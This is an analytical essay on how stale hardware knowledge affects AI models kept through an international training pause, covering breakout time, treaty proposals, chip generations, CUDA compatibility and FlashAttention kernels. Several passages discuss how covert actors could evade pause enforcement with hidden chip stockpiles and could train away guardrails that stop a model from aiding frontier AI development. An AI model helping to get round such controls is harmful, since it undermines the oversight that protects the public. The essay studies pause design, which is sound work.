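# How far out-of-date hardware knowledge limits AI models kept through a training pause

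## The question and the terms it needs

In AI policy debates, a pause is an agreed or imposed halt, lasting months or years, on training AI models above a set level. Training is the expensive stage, in which a developer uses thousands of chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights can run the model on far fewer chips, and a pause usually still allows this.

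Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, drafted a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last decades. Plan A, a scheme from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a shorter halt. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and start again in 2040.

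Neither scheme is in force, and the idea has powerful opponents. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that AI research should stop as soon as possible to make room for a deal with China, since getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. The length of a pause matters here because a model left unchanged for twenty years misses far more than one left unchanged for a year.

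### Breakout time

Anyone designing a pause has to plan for someone breaking it. Breakout time is how long a determined actor would need to get from what the pause permits to a prohibited AI system. Everyone else has that long to notice and respond. The idea is familiar from nuclear arms control. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), a foreign policy think tank, the shorthand measure of the deal's value is that, for a decade, it would give at least one year's warning if Iran set out to make a weapon.

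A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, applies the Iranian design to AI. It would set the limit on AI development low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would still need a long time to get from there to grave danger, meaning an AI that can improve itself without human help or one that enables biological attacks on people. The limit would not simply be today's frontier, or the first capability that is dangerous in itself. The proposal aims for a gap of at least two to three years. One actual year would give slow institutions time to act, and the rest is a margin for error, because AI progress is much harder to predict than uranium enrichment and an estimated year might turn out to be four months.

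The author concedes that the analogy fails at one point. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up work on the other half, but a strong AI model does speed up work on its successor, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. This is the reason for the most drastic part of the proposal, deleting the weights of the strongest models, at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author calls this a gut instinct. Deletion also can't push anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and which the author puts only six to eight months behind. Designers could instead keep a stronger model and permit smaller stocks of chips, with about the same breakout time.

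Any such estimate depends heavily on chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might break out quickly if the world's AI chips stay in place, but might need a decade or more if governments had decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them. Gan, an economist, models a pause between two countries and shows that a growing stock of computing power would shorten the time even while both comply. At the start, the lagging country is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With computing power doubling every six months, the same catch-up would take 5.74 months after two years of pause.

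Those numbers are illustrative, but the formula behind them leaves out the age of the models' knowledge. In the formula, the follower's own research goes faster with more computing power and more capable models, so a model of a given capability is as useful on the chips of the fifth year as on the chips of the first. If that assumption is wrong, breakout takes longer than the formula implies, and the question is how much longer.

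### What a retained model supplies

A retained model is an AI model from before the pause whose weights somebody has kept and can still run. It matters more as human expertise declines. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and their treaty would forbid much of that work. Over ten years, some of those people would retire or change fields, and the teams that knew how to keep thousands of chips working together would break up. The retained model would keep its skills, so a newcomer could ask it to write training code or diagnose an unstable training run, and could run many copies at once.

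Only rough figures exist for how much models help with such work today. The closest look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the research nonprofit spent 11 weeks reviewing company data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The doubling is uncertain, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The setting was favorable, with expert staff using current models, so the result is a poor guide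 to what a rusty team would get from an old model on unfamiliar hardware.

Some models have guardrails against this use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic built guardrails to keep Fable from helping with tasks relevant to frontier language model development. But anyone with the weights can try to train such guardrails away, so a pause cannot rely on them. Scher and colleagues describe a larger difficulty. Their treaty restricts training, but they write that an AI able to automate much of AI development would also require controls on running models, which would be more invasive.

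### One multiplication, from program to chip

The phrase "engineering knowledge" is vague, and some of the knowledge it covers ages faster than the rest. Following a single operation down through the machinery helps separate the parts.

Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a training program multiplies an 8,192-by-8,192 table of data by a table of weights of the same size. This takes one short line of Python, which can look the same whatever chip runs it. Running that line takes about 1.1 trillion multiplications and additions.

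That work is done by an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). At two bytes per number, each table fills about 134 megabytes, while the fast memory beside each processing unit on a typical GPU holds only a few hundred kilobytes. The tables therefore have to be cut up by a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. This kernel might divide the result into 4,096 square tiles, each 128 numbers on a side. For each tile, it fetches the matching strips of the two input tables piece by piece, multiplies the pieces, adds the products to a running total and writes the finished tile to main memory. A good kernel fetches the next pieces while the chip multiplies the current ones, whereas a poor kernel gives the right answer but leaves the arithmetic units idle half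 the time.

A compiler then translates the kernel into the chip's instruction set, the basic commands that the chip can execute. On recent accelerators, a single command can multiply a small block of numbers if the numbers are laid out in memory as the command requires.

Frontier models are too large for one chip. If eight accelerators share this multiplication, each can hold an eighth of the weight table's columns and compute an eighth of the result's columns. If the next line of the program needs the whole result on every chip, the accelerators have to exchange their parts. They do this over the interconnect, the links and switches that carry data between accelerators, and a communication library schedules the traffic. The software stack is everything between the line of Python and the chip: the framework that picks a kernel, the libraries of ready-made kernels, the compilers, and the drivers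 that let the operating system control the hardware. Layers closer to the chip tend to depend more on its details.

A retained model can make mistakes at each of these levels, with different consequences. If it uses an instruction that the new chip lacks, compilation fails and the user knows within seconds. If it sizes the tiles for the old chip's memory, the program may give correct results at half the speed, and the user pays for twice the chip time without learning why. If it misjudges the interconnect, the problem may appear only when thousands of accelerators run together. Testing a model's skill at writing kernels for one chip therefore doesn't show whether it can handle a full training run, which also has to survive broken machines, stalled links and corrupted data for weeks.

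A retained model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. Its effective cutoff for a given subject, the date up to which it knows that subject well, is often earlier. If a chip went on sale a month before the knowledge cutoff, the data will include a manual and some press coverage, but few worked examples and hardly any bug reports, because people write those after they have used a chip for a while. Such a chip is an unfamiliar target, which here means any chip or programming language that was absent or nearly absent from a model's training data.

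### Out of date and still useful

It is tempting to go straight from "the model's knowledge is years old" to "the model is no use". That step runs together two quantities. Take one project, restarting frontier training after a pause, and imagine it done three ways: with no model at all, with the retained model as it stands, and with the same model brought up to date. Call the times *T*(none), *T*(old) and *T*(updated). Then:

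- staleness delay = *T*(old) − *T*(updated)
- retained advantage = *T*(none) − *T*(old)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the project takes 40 months without a model, 18 with the retained one and 12 with the updated one. The staleness delay is six months, which makes the project 50% longer than it would be with the updated model. The retained advantage is 22 months, so the model saves its user a lot of time even though it is badly out of date. The retained advantage could be negative if a team followed confident advice about the wrong chip for long enough, but a team that noticed would stop asking the model.

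Different policies depend on different terms in this sum. Relying on hardware drift alone to protect a pause assumes a large staleness delay. The case for deleting weights depends on the retained advantage. If a somewhat weaker open-weight model survives on private disks, deletion only sets the team back from the strongest model to that one, so it gains less time than the full retained advantage.

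Waiting periods for new models offer a similar comparison on a smaller scale. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and superintelligence arrived about four months later than without the wait. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind. This is some reason to expect that an older model keeps much of its value, but it is limited evidence about a long pause. The older model in the simulation is slightly less capable than the newest one and weeks out of date, whereas a model kept through a long pause may be as capable as any the rules allow but lack knowledge of years of new hardware.

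### Decay, or a new manual

One might expect frozen knowledge to become irrelevant over those years as hardware changes, because speed on an accelerator depends on details that differ on a new chip. Old knowledge may also do harm, since a model that has seen thousands of kernels for the old chip can produce fluent old-chip code for the new one. Not all the valuable know-how reaches public text, either. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as aimed at removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Public know-how could be even scarcer during a pause, because nobody would be lawfully running frontier training on the new chips and writing down what went wrong.

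The opposite expectation is that a capable model can work on a new chip once it has read the manual. Chip makers write manuals for engineers who have never seen the chip. Matrix multiplication will be the same operation in ten years, and the general methods (cutting the tables into tiles, fetching data ahead of time, splitting the columns among chips) are not specific to any one product. A model can read hundreds of pages in minutes, write a kernel, run it and revise it using device feedback, which means the compiler errors, test results and timings that come from running code on a chip or simulator. On this view, an older cutoff date only means that the model has more to read.

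People with either view can agree that the model starts out wrong about the new chip. They disagree about how hard its errors are to correct, and much of that difficulty comes from outside the model. A team restarting after the pause may not have the manual or any of the new chips to test on. Even with both, some mistakes will not show up until the team has ten thousand chips running.

An analyst therefore starts by asking whether the terms of the pause keep new chips and software from arriving. If they do, the retained model's knowledge still applies and the staleness delay is small, regardless of other factors. If they don't, the analyst works out which layers of the stack change, and how much worse the model does on those than on the layers it knows. That loss is an upper estimate, because documents, further training and device feedback will each recover some of it. Whole clusters need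 their own evidence, since results from single chips are not a guide to them. The analyst then compares the model with human engineers, who are the alternative to using it and would also return from a pause with a gap in their knowledge. Finally, the analyst converts the remaining loss into months and compares it with the two or three years that a pause may depend on.

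## Whether new hardware would arrive during a pause

A retained model's knowledge of chips goes out of date only as fast as the chips change. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, introduced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the Blackwell series in 2024, and has since aimed for a new generation every year. At that pace, the model's knowledge would fall one generation behind every year or two during a pause. Whether chip makers could keep up that pace depends on the terms of the pause, and the proposals under discussion differ widely in how they treat chips.

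### A wait of weeks or months

The mildest proposal, from Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is barely a pause. It would write the 60-to-90-day wait for new models into law to limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

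This rule does not stop American companies from buying new chips. A 90-day wait has about a one-in-eight chance of including a launch if a new generation comes out every two years, and about a one-in-four chance if one comes out every year. A launch would hardly matter, because companies keep training models under this rule and each new model is trained on more recent data.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a somewhat longer halt that could happen if governments fail to agree on a global one. The leading safety-minded companies would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts, perhaps two months, perhaps six. Even in six months, at most one new chip would launch, and few data centers would have it in quantity by the end.

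### A cap on AI that leaves chips free to improve

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would last long enough for hardware to change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors would check that every new chip went to an audited data center. Factories would keep making chips, and designers would keep improving them. The plan includes some cheap measures to slow that improvement, but stopping it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown, which the planners prefer to avoid.

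Companies would also keep training models under a ceiling that both countries raise together, until the halt in the mid-2030s. A model kept through that halt would know the chips of the early 2030s, and its knowledge would start to age in about 2035 rather than on the day of the deal. By 2040 it would have missed two or three chip generations at Nvidia's older pace, or five at the newer one. It could miss more, because in the scenario, millions of AIs as capable as top human experts work through those years, and some could design chips.

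Another part of the plan might deliberately create unfamiliar hardware. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to roughly double, hidden training on ordinary computers would become a worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the options under Plan A would then be a tradable cap on those chips, a redesign to prevent AI training on them, or both. An older model would have no information about the redesigned chips, which would be built to resist the training its user wanted to do.

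New generations of chips would still arrive during a pause that capped only training, though probably more slowly. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes AI progress to a surge of investment and to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computing as transistors shrink. wolajacy thinks a pause would probably scare off investors and leave only Moore's law. But a cap on training would leave inference, the running of finished models, legal and profitable. The research firm Alpine Macro expects demand for inference to far outpace demand for training in the coming years, according to a summary of its note in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025).

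The length of a pause agreement is harder to predict than the pace of new chips. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties on American and Russian warheads held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. A two-year pause might bring a single new generation of chips, while a twenty-year pause could bring ten or more if anything like the present pace held.

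### A halt that reaches the chip factories

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict new hardware the most, though it doesn't ban chip production. Article VI lets factories make AI chips only while inspectors can track each one from fabrication to a declared data center. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, leaving enough to replace aging chips and allow modest expansion. The treaty controls chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Selling one requires the council's unanimous approval, even between members, because a factory can produce chips for many years, while a chip is useful for a few.

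Article VIII of the treaty restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to fabricate them. More efficient chips would make cheating easier, since a data center that draws less electricity is easier to hide. Once the treaty's technical body classes a line of research as banned, members may not fund it, teach it or publish it.

Under these two articles, a factory could make much the same chip year after year, and the hardware in the fifteenth year might be what a retained model already knew in the first. But the draft leaves some room for change because it bans some restricted research and allows the rest to continue under monitoring. The technical body decides which research belongs in each category. The commentary describes research on better chip designs as banned, but the article itself doesn't settle whether it is. A company might also have a finished design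 when the treaty takes effect. Article VIII restricts research, and neither article plainly forbids making chips from an existing design.

The inspections would also change the hardware. Article VII allows limits on chips' speed, their numerical precision and the bandwidth between them, so that inspectors can tell permitted uses from training. The treaty also calls for research into better monitoring technology, which could include locks built into the chips. Citing an earlier estimate, Scher and colleagues expect locks that could withstand a competent government to take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two, and producing new chips with the locks inside might take four. Someone breaking out of the treaty in the tenth year could therefore find chips with familiar arithmetic units but security features developed after all the pre-pause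 models were trained.

Enforcement would also be looser for chips than for AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, while the main hardware companies employ about a million people, so they suggest monitoring the hardware companies rather than individual engineers.

*AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, the September 2026 proposal based on the Iran deal, identifies ASML, a Dutch company, as a simpler point of control. ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and governments could order it to stop. Factories could still run the machines they have, so the order would limit new capacity, but designers could keep changing the chips those machines print.

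No replacement for the draft treaty has appeared. The *Summary* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in May 2026 condenses the same text. Outside the institute, Lifland calls the draft Plan S and lists it beside Plan A as a deal worth negotiating. Since the two plans differ so much on chips, an analyst can't assume that a pause would come with a hardware freeze, or without one.

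### A hidden stock of old chips

Someone who cheats on the agreement may never use a new chip. Under both plans, inspectors watch the factories, so a secret stockpile would consist mainly of chips made before the agreement, which a model from the same period knows best. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and assumes that a government hides the rest. It calculates that a project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This delay comes entirely from the shortage of computing power, not from outdated knowledge of hardware.

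Someone with even a small stockpile of chips could quickly exceed the treaty's training limit. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations and two years to reach the limit of 10^24. At the same optimistic rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in 12 days and ten times the limit in about four months. A run of 10^26 operations would take them a little over three years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 such chips but are unsure about one with 1,000. These figures leave out the difficulty of keeping 1,000 chips working together for months, though a model with knowledge of those chips can at least help with that.

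### How long old chips last

A hidden stockpile of chips is a threat only while the chips still work. The best-known evidence on chip lifetimes is Alpine Macro's claim, reported by Ma, that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Chips of that age in December 2025 dated from 2017 or 2018, so hardware in use at the start of an eight-year pause could still be working at the end.

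The claim is second-hand, though, and Alpine made it in reply to the investor Michael Burry, who had accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. Burry expected them to understate the loss in value by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while Alpine argued that old chips keep their value well. Full utilization is also weak evidence of how many chips have failed, because Google could keep its surviving TPUs busy whether it had lost a tenth of them or half. And Alpine was discussing inference, where one failed chip does less harm than in a training run that needs thousands of chips to work in sync.

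Scher and colleagues describe the life of an AI chip as typically only a few years, but chips may remain usable for longer, since owners often retire working ones because newer chips do more for the same electricity. That reason for replacing chips would disappear under a freeze on chip design, and it wouldn't matter anyway to a covert developer with no access to new ones.

How much of a chip stockpile survives a pause lasting decades depends mostly on the failure rate. As an illustration, if 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, two-thirds would be left after eight years and a little over a third after 20. At 20% a year, a sixth would be left after eight years and about 1% after 20. At either rate, plenty of old chips would remain after a pause of a few years.

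Replacement parts would be hard to get under the draft treaty. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell components from them without permission. A covert owner would have to strip some machines for parts to keep others running, and would run short of power supplies and network switches as well as chips.

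Software is less of an obstacle. Chip makers do stop supporting old products. Version 13 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, came out in 2025 and no longer compiles code for the V100, a chip from 2017. But version 12 still does, and anyone who saved a copy can keep using it with the drivers and operating system of its time. This is close to ideal for users of a retained model, because the model learned from code written for those versions. An archived software stack also preserves improvements made after a chip's launch. According to Alpine, better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The owner of an archived stack misses any later gains and security fixes, but that is a small loss for a cluster that stays off the internet.

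### Cheaper computing against stale knowledge

If better chips do arrive, they make prohibited training cheaper. People who study pauses call the result a hardware overhang, a supply of computing power that builds up while the rules forbid its use for frontier training and that someone could then use all at once. A reader commented on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, that AI may be unusual because it may depend more than most technologies on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause. Most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up while that research is paused.

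The trend behind this argument is real. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, writes that better hardware and algorithms quickly reduce the cost of training models that were recently state of the art. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. According to Astral Codex Ten, training runs that now fill a city-sized data center may eventually fit on a university's machines, and at that point inspectors could not find them all.

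An overhang can also make limits unsafe that looked safe at the start. In an example from *AI breakout time*, a country that keeps GPT-6 has about the same breakout time as a country that keeps the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. If chips then double in speed, the first country gains as much as if it had doubled its number of chips, without breaking a limit on that number. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring computing power in units of one H100.

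The overhang argument and the staleness argument start from the same new chips and reach opposite conclusions about breakout time. A small calculation shows when each one wins. Let *R* be the months that a prohibited training run takes on the old chips, *s* the factor by which the new chips are faster, and *D* the extra months that an out-of-date model costs its user on the new chips. With equal numbers of each chip, the user can choose between:

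- old chips: *R* months
- new chips: *R*/*s* + *D* months

With an updated model, the new chips would take *R*/*s* months. The staleness delay is therefore *D* or *R* − *R*/*s*, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the run takes 24 months on the old chips and the new ones are eight times as fast, so a model with up-to-date hardware knowledge would finish in three months. If stale knowledge adds six months, the run takes nine months on the new chips, and breakout is 15 months shorter than without them. If stale knowledge would add 30 months, the user stays with the old chips and takes 24 months. The staleness delay is then 21 months compared with an updated model, but the pause gains nothing from the new hardware, because breakout takes as long as it would have without the new chips.

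New hardware can lengthen breakout only when the old chips are no longer available. Without them, the user in the last example would need 33 months. Old chips might be gone because they wore out, because inspectors destroyed them, or because data center owners replaced them to save electricity. All three are more likely in a pause of several decades that leaves chip design unrestricted. Such a pause also produces the largest overhang, and stale knowledge would have to delay the user by years to offset it. Freezing chip design is probably the better choice for someone designing a pause, because it removes most of the overhang and most of the delay from stale knowledge. The retained model stays useful, but its user gets no cheaper computing.

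The table shows the number of new hardware generations if one is released every two years and if one is released every year. A chip released shortly before a model's knowledge cutoff can add one more to the count.

| Pause | Terms on chips | Length | Unfamiliar generations by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model (Amodei) | No limit on new designs | 60 to 90 days | Usually none; between a 1-in-12 and a 1-in-4 chance of one |
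| Joint halt by leading companies (Alexander) | No limit on new designs | 2 to 6 months | None or one |
| Cap on AI while chips improve (Plan A) | New chips go to audited data centers | 5 years | Two or three at the slower pace, five at the faster |
| The same terms, kept much longer | New chips go to audited data centers | 20 years | 10 to 20, if either pace lasts |
| Halt that also restricts chip research (Scher and colleagues) | Tracked production, a possible yearly limit, restrictions on better designs | Decades | None to two: a design finished before the halt, and a version with monitoring built in |
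| Covert project on hidden old chips | Chips escape the terms | Until the chips fail | None |

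## What changes between accelerator generations and what carries over

The number of chip generations in a pause shows how often a retained model would have to work with unfamiliar hardware, but not how much of its knowledge each generation makes useless. That knowledge ranges from arithmetic that predates the GPU to the exact form of an instruction that exists on only one chip.

### Knowledge that survives a new chip

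Knowledge of the mathematics stays current longest because the mathematics doesn't depend on the chip. Large language models still use the transformer, a design from 2017, and its two main operations are matrix multiplication and attention. Attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens around it. It multiplies a table of queries by a table of keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. A step called softmax then takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by its row's total, which gives weights that add up to one in each row. Attention uses these weights to average a table of values. The basic ways of splitting the work among chips also carry over, although the best split depends on how the chips are linked.

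Even the newest kernels can rely on old methods. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell chips that starts the longest jobs first, a scheduling rule from a 1969 paper on dividing work among processors. The rule works on any GPU. On the H200, from the older Hopper generation, it made standard attention 4% to 8% faster and a common variant 7% to 14% faster.

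Frameworks also change slowly, though the two main ones, PyTorch and JAX, sometimes replace functions. JAX, for instance, has moved users from an older function for splitting work among chips to newer ones. A model whose training data covers only the older function may write code that produces a warning or an error, but the newer functions do much the same job.

Knowledge of kernel languages ages faster. Nvidia's CUDA dates from 2006, and Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that each generation of Nvidia's GPUs has added features without changing the basic way of programming them. Two newer languages, Triton and Pallas, leave more of a new chip's details to the compiler, so programmers need to know fewer of them. In Triton, programmers describe operations on whole tiles, and Pallas does a similar job for JAX on both GPUs and Google's TPUs. The resulting kernels are slower, though. On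 Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, Zadouri and colleagues' kernel ran up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version, even though the Triton version used instructions specific to the B200.

New languages also appear. Zadouri and colleagues used CuTe-DSL, a Python-based language that Nvidia released in 2025. Their main kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for its C++ predecessor. A model with a 2024 cutoff has no CuTe-DSL code in its training data, though the data would include many of the same ideas from CUTLASS, the older C++ library on which Nvidia modeled the language.

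### Matrix instructions from Hopper to Rubin

Chip-specific instructions go out of date fastest. Nvidia followed Hopper, the architecture of the H100, with Blackwell, and in January 2026 it launched Rubin, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026). All three architectures divide the chip into more than a hundred processing units. Each unit contains Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. Each generation has changed how a kernel uses them.

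To multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 tables of 16-bit numbers, a kernel builds up a 128-by-128 tile of the result in 512 steps, each covering 16 columns of the first table and 16 rows of the second. On Hopper, one instruction handles 64 rows of the tile, so each step takes two instructions. The tile's 16,384 running totals stay in registers, which are each thread's own small, fast storage. If 128 threads share the tile, the totals fill half the registers each thread can have, which leaves little room for other work.

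On Blackwell, one instruction covers all 128 rows, and a single thread can start it. The results go into tensor memory, a new 256-kilobyte store in each processing unit. A kernel has to reserve space there, copy results out when it needs them and release the space afterwards. Hopper code contains none of these steps, so a programmer converting it has to reorganize the kernel around the new memory as well as rename the instruction.

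Rubin changes less. According to Nvidia's description of the architecture, its Tensor Cores process twice as much data along the direction in which a multiplication adds up its products. A multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell takes two on Rubin, so the 512 steps in the example would become 256 if the doubling applies to 16-bit numbers. But the documentation for Triton's *NVIDIA Rubin* module lists the same family of matrix instructions and the same layout for tensor memory as Blackwell. Rubin also has new features, including a way to compress attention scores by keeping two out of every four. A Blackwell-style kernel could ignore these features and lose only the speed they offer.

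| | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2020 | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| Main matrix instruction | `mma` | `wgmma` | `tcgen05.mma` | `tcgen05.mma` |
| Where results go | Registers | Registers | Tensor memory | Tensor memory |
| Notable new number format | BF16 (16 bits) | FP8 (8 bits) | FP4 (4 bits) | None as large a change |
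| Nvidia's version number | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.7 |

Chips with the same generation name can also differ. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips for data centers and for gaming computers, and only the data center chips have tensor memory and the instructions that use it. *MpFA* (2026), a paper on low-precision attention, explains that kernels written for the gaming chips therefore can't make full use of the data center chips. A model trained mainly on hobbyists' Blackwell code would not have learned the best way to program the Blackwell chips in a training cluster.

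### Which old code still runs

Nvidia designed CUDA so that new GPUs can run old programs. A program can include finished machine code for a particular chip, or code in PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's driver translates for whatever chip it finds. According to Nvidia's guide to compiling for Blackwell, the guarantee depends on the form of the code and on a letter that the programmer may add to the target's name:

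- Ordinary PTX runs on the chip version it targets and on all later ones.
- Ordinary machine code runs on the same or later versions with the same first number. Code for version 8.0 runs on 8.6, but not on 9.0.
- Code with an "f" runs only within a family of chips, such as versions 10.0 and 10.3 of Blackwell.
- Code with an "a" runs on one version only, even if it is PTX.

Nvidia introduced the "a" class with Hopper and the "f" class with Blackwell, mostly for Tensor Core features. The guarantee therefore excludes much of the code that makes a chip fast at matrix multiplication. FlashAttention-2, an attention kernel from July 2023, uses general instructions that date from the Ampere generation, and Zadouri and colleagues still ran it on a B200. FlashAttention-3, released a year later, uses instructions specific to Hopper and doesn't run on the B200.

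The break between Blackwell and Rubin looks smaller. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*, from September 2026, gives Rubin's version as 10.7. Nvidia's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*, the manual for PTX, says that family code works on every later chip in the same family, and the compiling guide extends this to any later version that begins with 10. By that rule, Blackwell code marked "f" should run on Rubin, but a team would at least have to recompile code marked "a", which would not.

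Incompatible code normally produces an error message, but only if the program checks for errors. In one example from the compiling guide, a small program containing machine code for version 7.5 runs on a version 8.9 GPU. The GPU never executes the kernel, but the program still prints its closing line and ends without reporting an error. A retained model that leaves out these checks can make an otherwise easy problem confusing.

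Most programmers never write this kind of code. They call Nvidia's libraries, which contain separate code for different chips and which Nvidia updates. A retained model that calls a current library doesn't need to know much about the new instructions. A team that has new chips but no current libraries depends much more on what the model knows or can work out.

### Number formats change the training recipe

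Chip makers also gain speed by using fewer bits per number. Hopper added 8-bit arithmetic, which multiplies numbers twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and Blackwell added 4-bit arithmetic. These formats affect the accuracy of training as well as its speed, so a mistake in using them can harm training without producing an error message.

With 4 bits there are only 16 possible codes, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so the software stores a scale alongside each small block of numbers. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, uses blocks of 16. One unusually large number in a block can cause small ones to round to zero. If the largest number is 0.6, the scale can be 0.1, and the format stores 0.4 exactly, as a 4. If the block also contains a 12, the scale has to be 2, and 0.4 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

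The rules for arranging these blocks depend on the hardware. Hopper's 8-bit instruction already accepts only one of the two memory layouts that its 16-bit instruction accepts. *FLAMIA* (2026) explains that on Blackwell, the numbers in a block must lie along the direction in which a multiplication sums its products. Training attention involves six tables, and each is used in two multiplications that sum in different directions, so a kernel would usually need two rounded copies of every table. Making these copies can take up a substantial part of the time saved by the faster arithmetic.

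*FLAMIA* (November 2026) avoids the second copy by giving 32 consecutive tokens one shared scale. But sharing a scale makes the rounding of one token depend on others, including later tokens that must stay hidden while a language model is trained to predict the next one, so the kernel has to control that dependence. An AI model whose knowledge covered only 16-bit training might write a kernel that compiles and runs at full speed but leaks information from later tokens. To find the fault, the team would have to compare a training run that used the kernel with a slower run in a familiar format. The team could also stay with 16-bit numbers, which the new chips still support, and accept the lower speed.

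### FlashAttention on two new chips

FlashAttention is a series of free attention kernels that computer scientist Tri Dao and colleagues started in 2022. A simple attention program writes the full table of scores to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention processes the scores in tiles and never writes out the full table, which saves a great deal of time on any GPU. Dao released the second version in July 2023, 16 months after Nvidia announced the H100.

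FlashAttention-2 ran on the H100 but reached only 35% of the chip's peak speed, while good kernels for plain matrix multiplication reached 80% to 90%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the gap to FlashAttention-2's use of instructions from the previous generation, Ampere. The larger reason is that FlashAttention-2 made little use of the H100's ability to load data, multiply matrices and calculate exponentials at the same time in separate circuits, so the Tensor Cores were often idle until other work finished.

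FlashAttention-3 came out in July 2024. It assigns some threads to load data and others to calculate, and alternates two groups so that one does its softmax while the Tensor Cores multiply for the other. In one test, this alternation alone raised speed from 570 trillion operations per second to 620 to 640 trillion. The finished kernel reached up to 740 trillion, 75% of the chip's peak. It was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights.

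Blackwell then created a different bottleneck. The B200's Tensor Cores do twice as many multiplications per clock cycle as the H100's, but its circuits for exponentials are no faster. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that, for one typical tile, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles on the B200. By the same arithmetic, the multiplications take 2,048 cycles on the H100, which leaves ample time to compute the exponentials in parallel. In the backward pass, the B200 spends more time moving data within each processing unit than multiplying.

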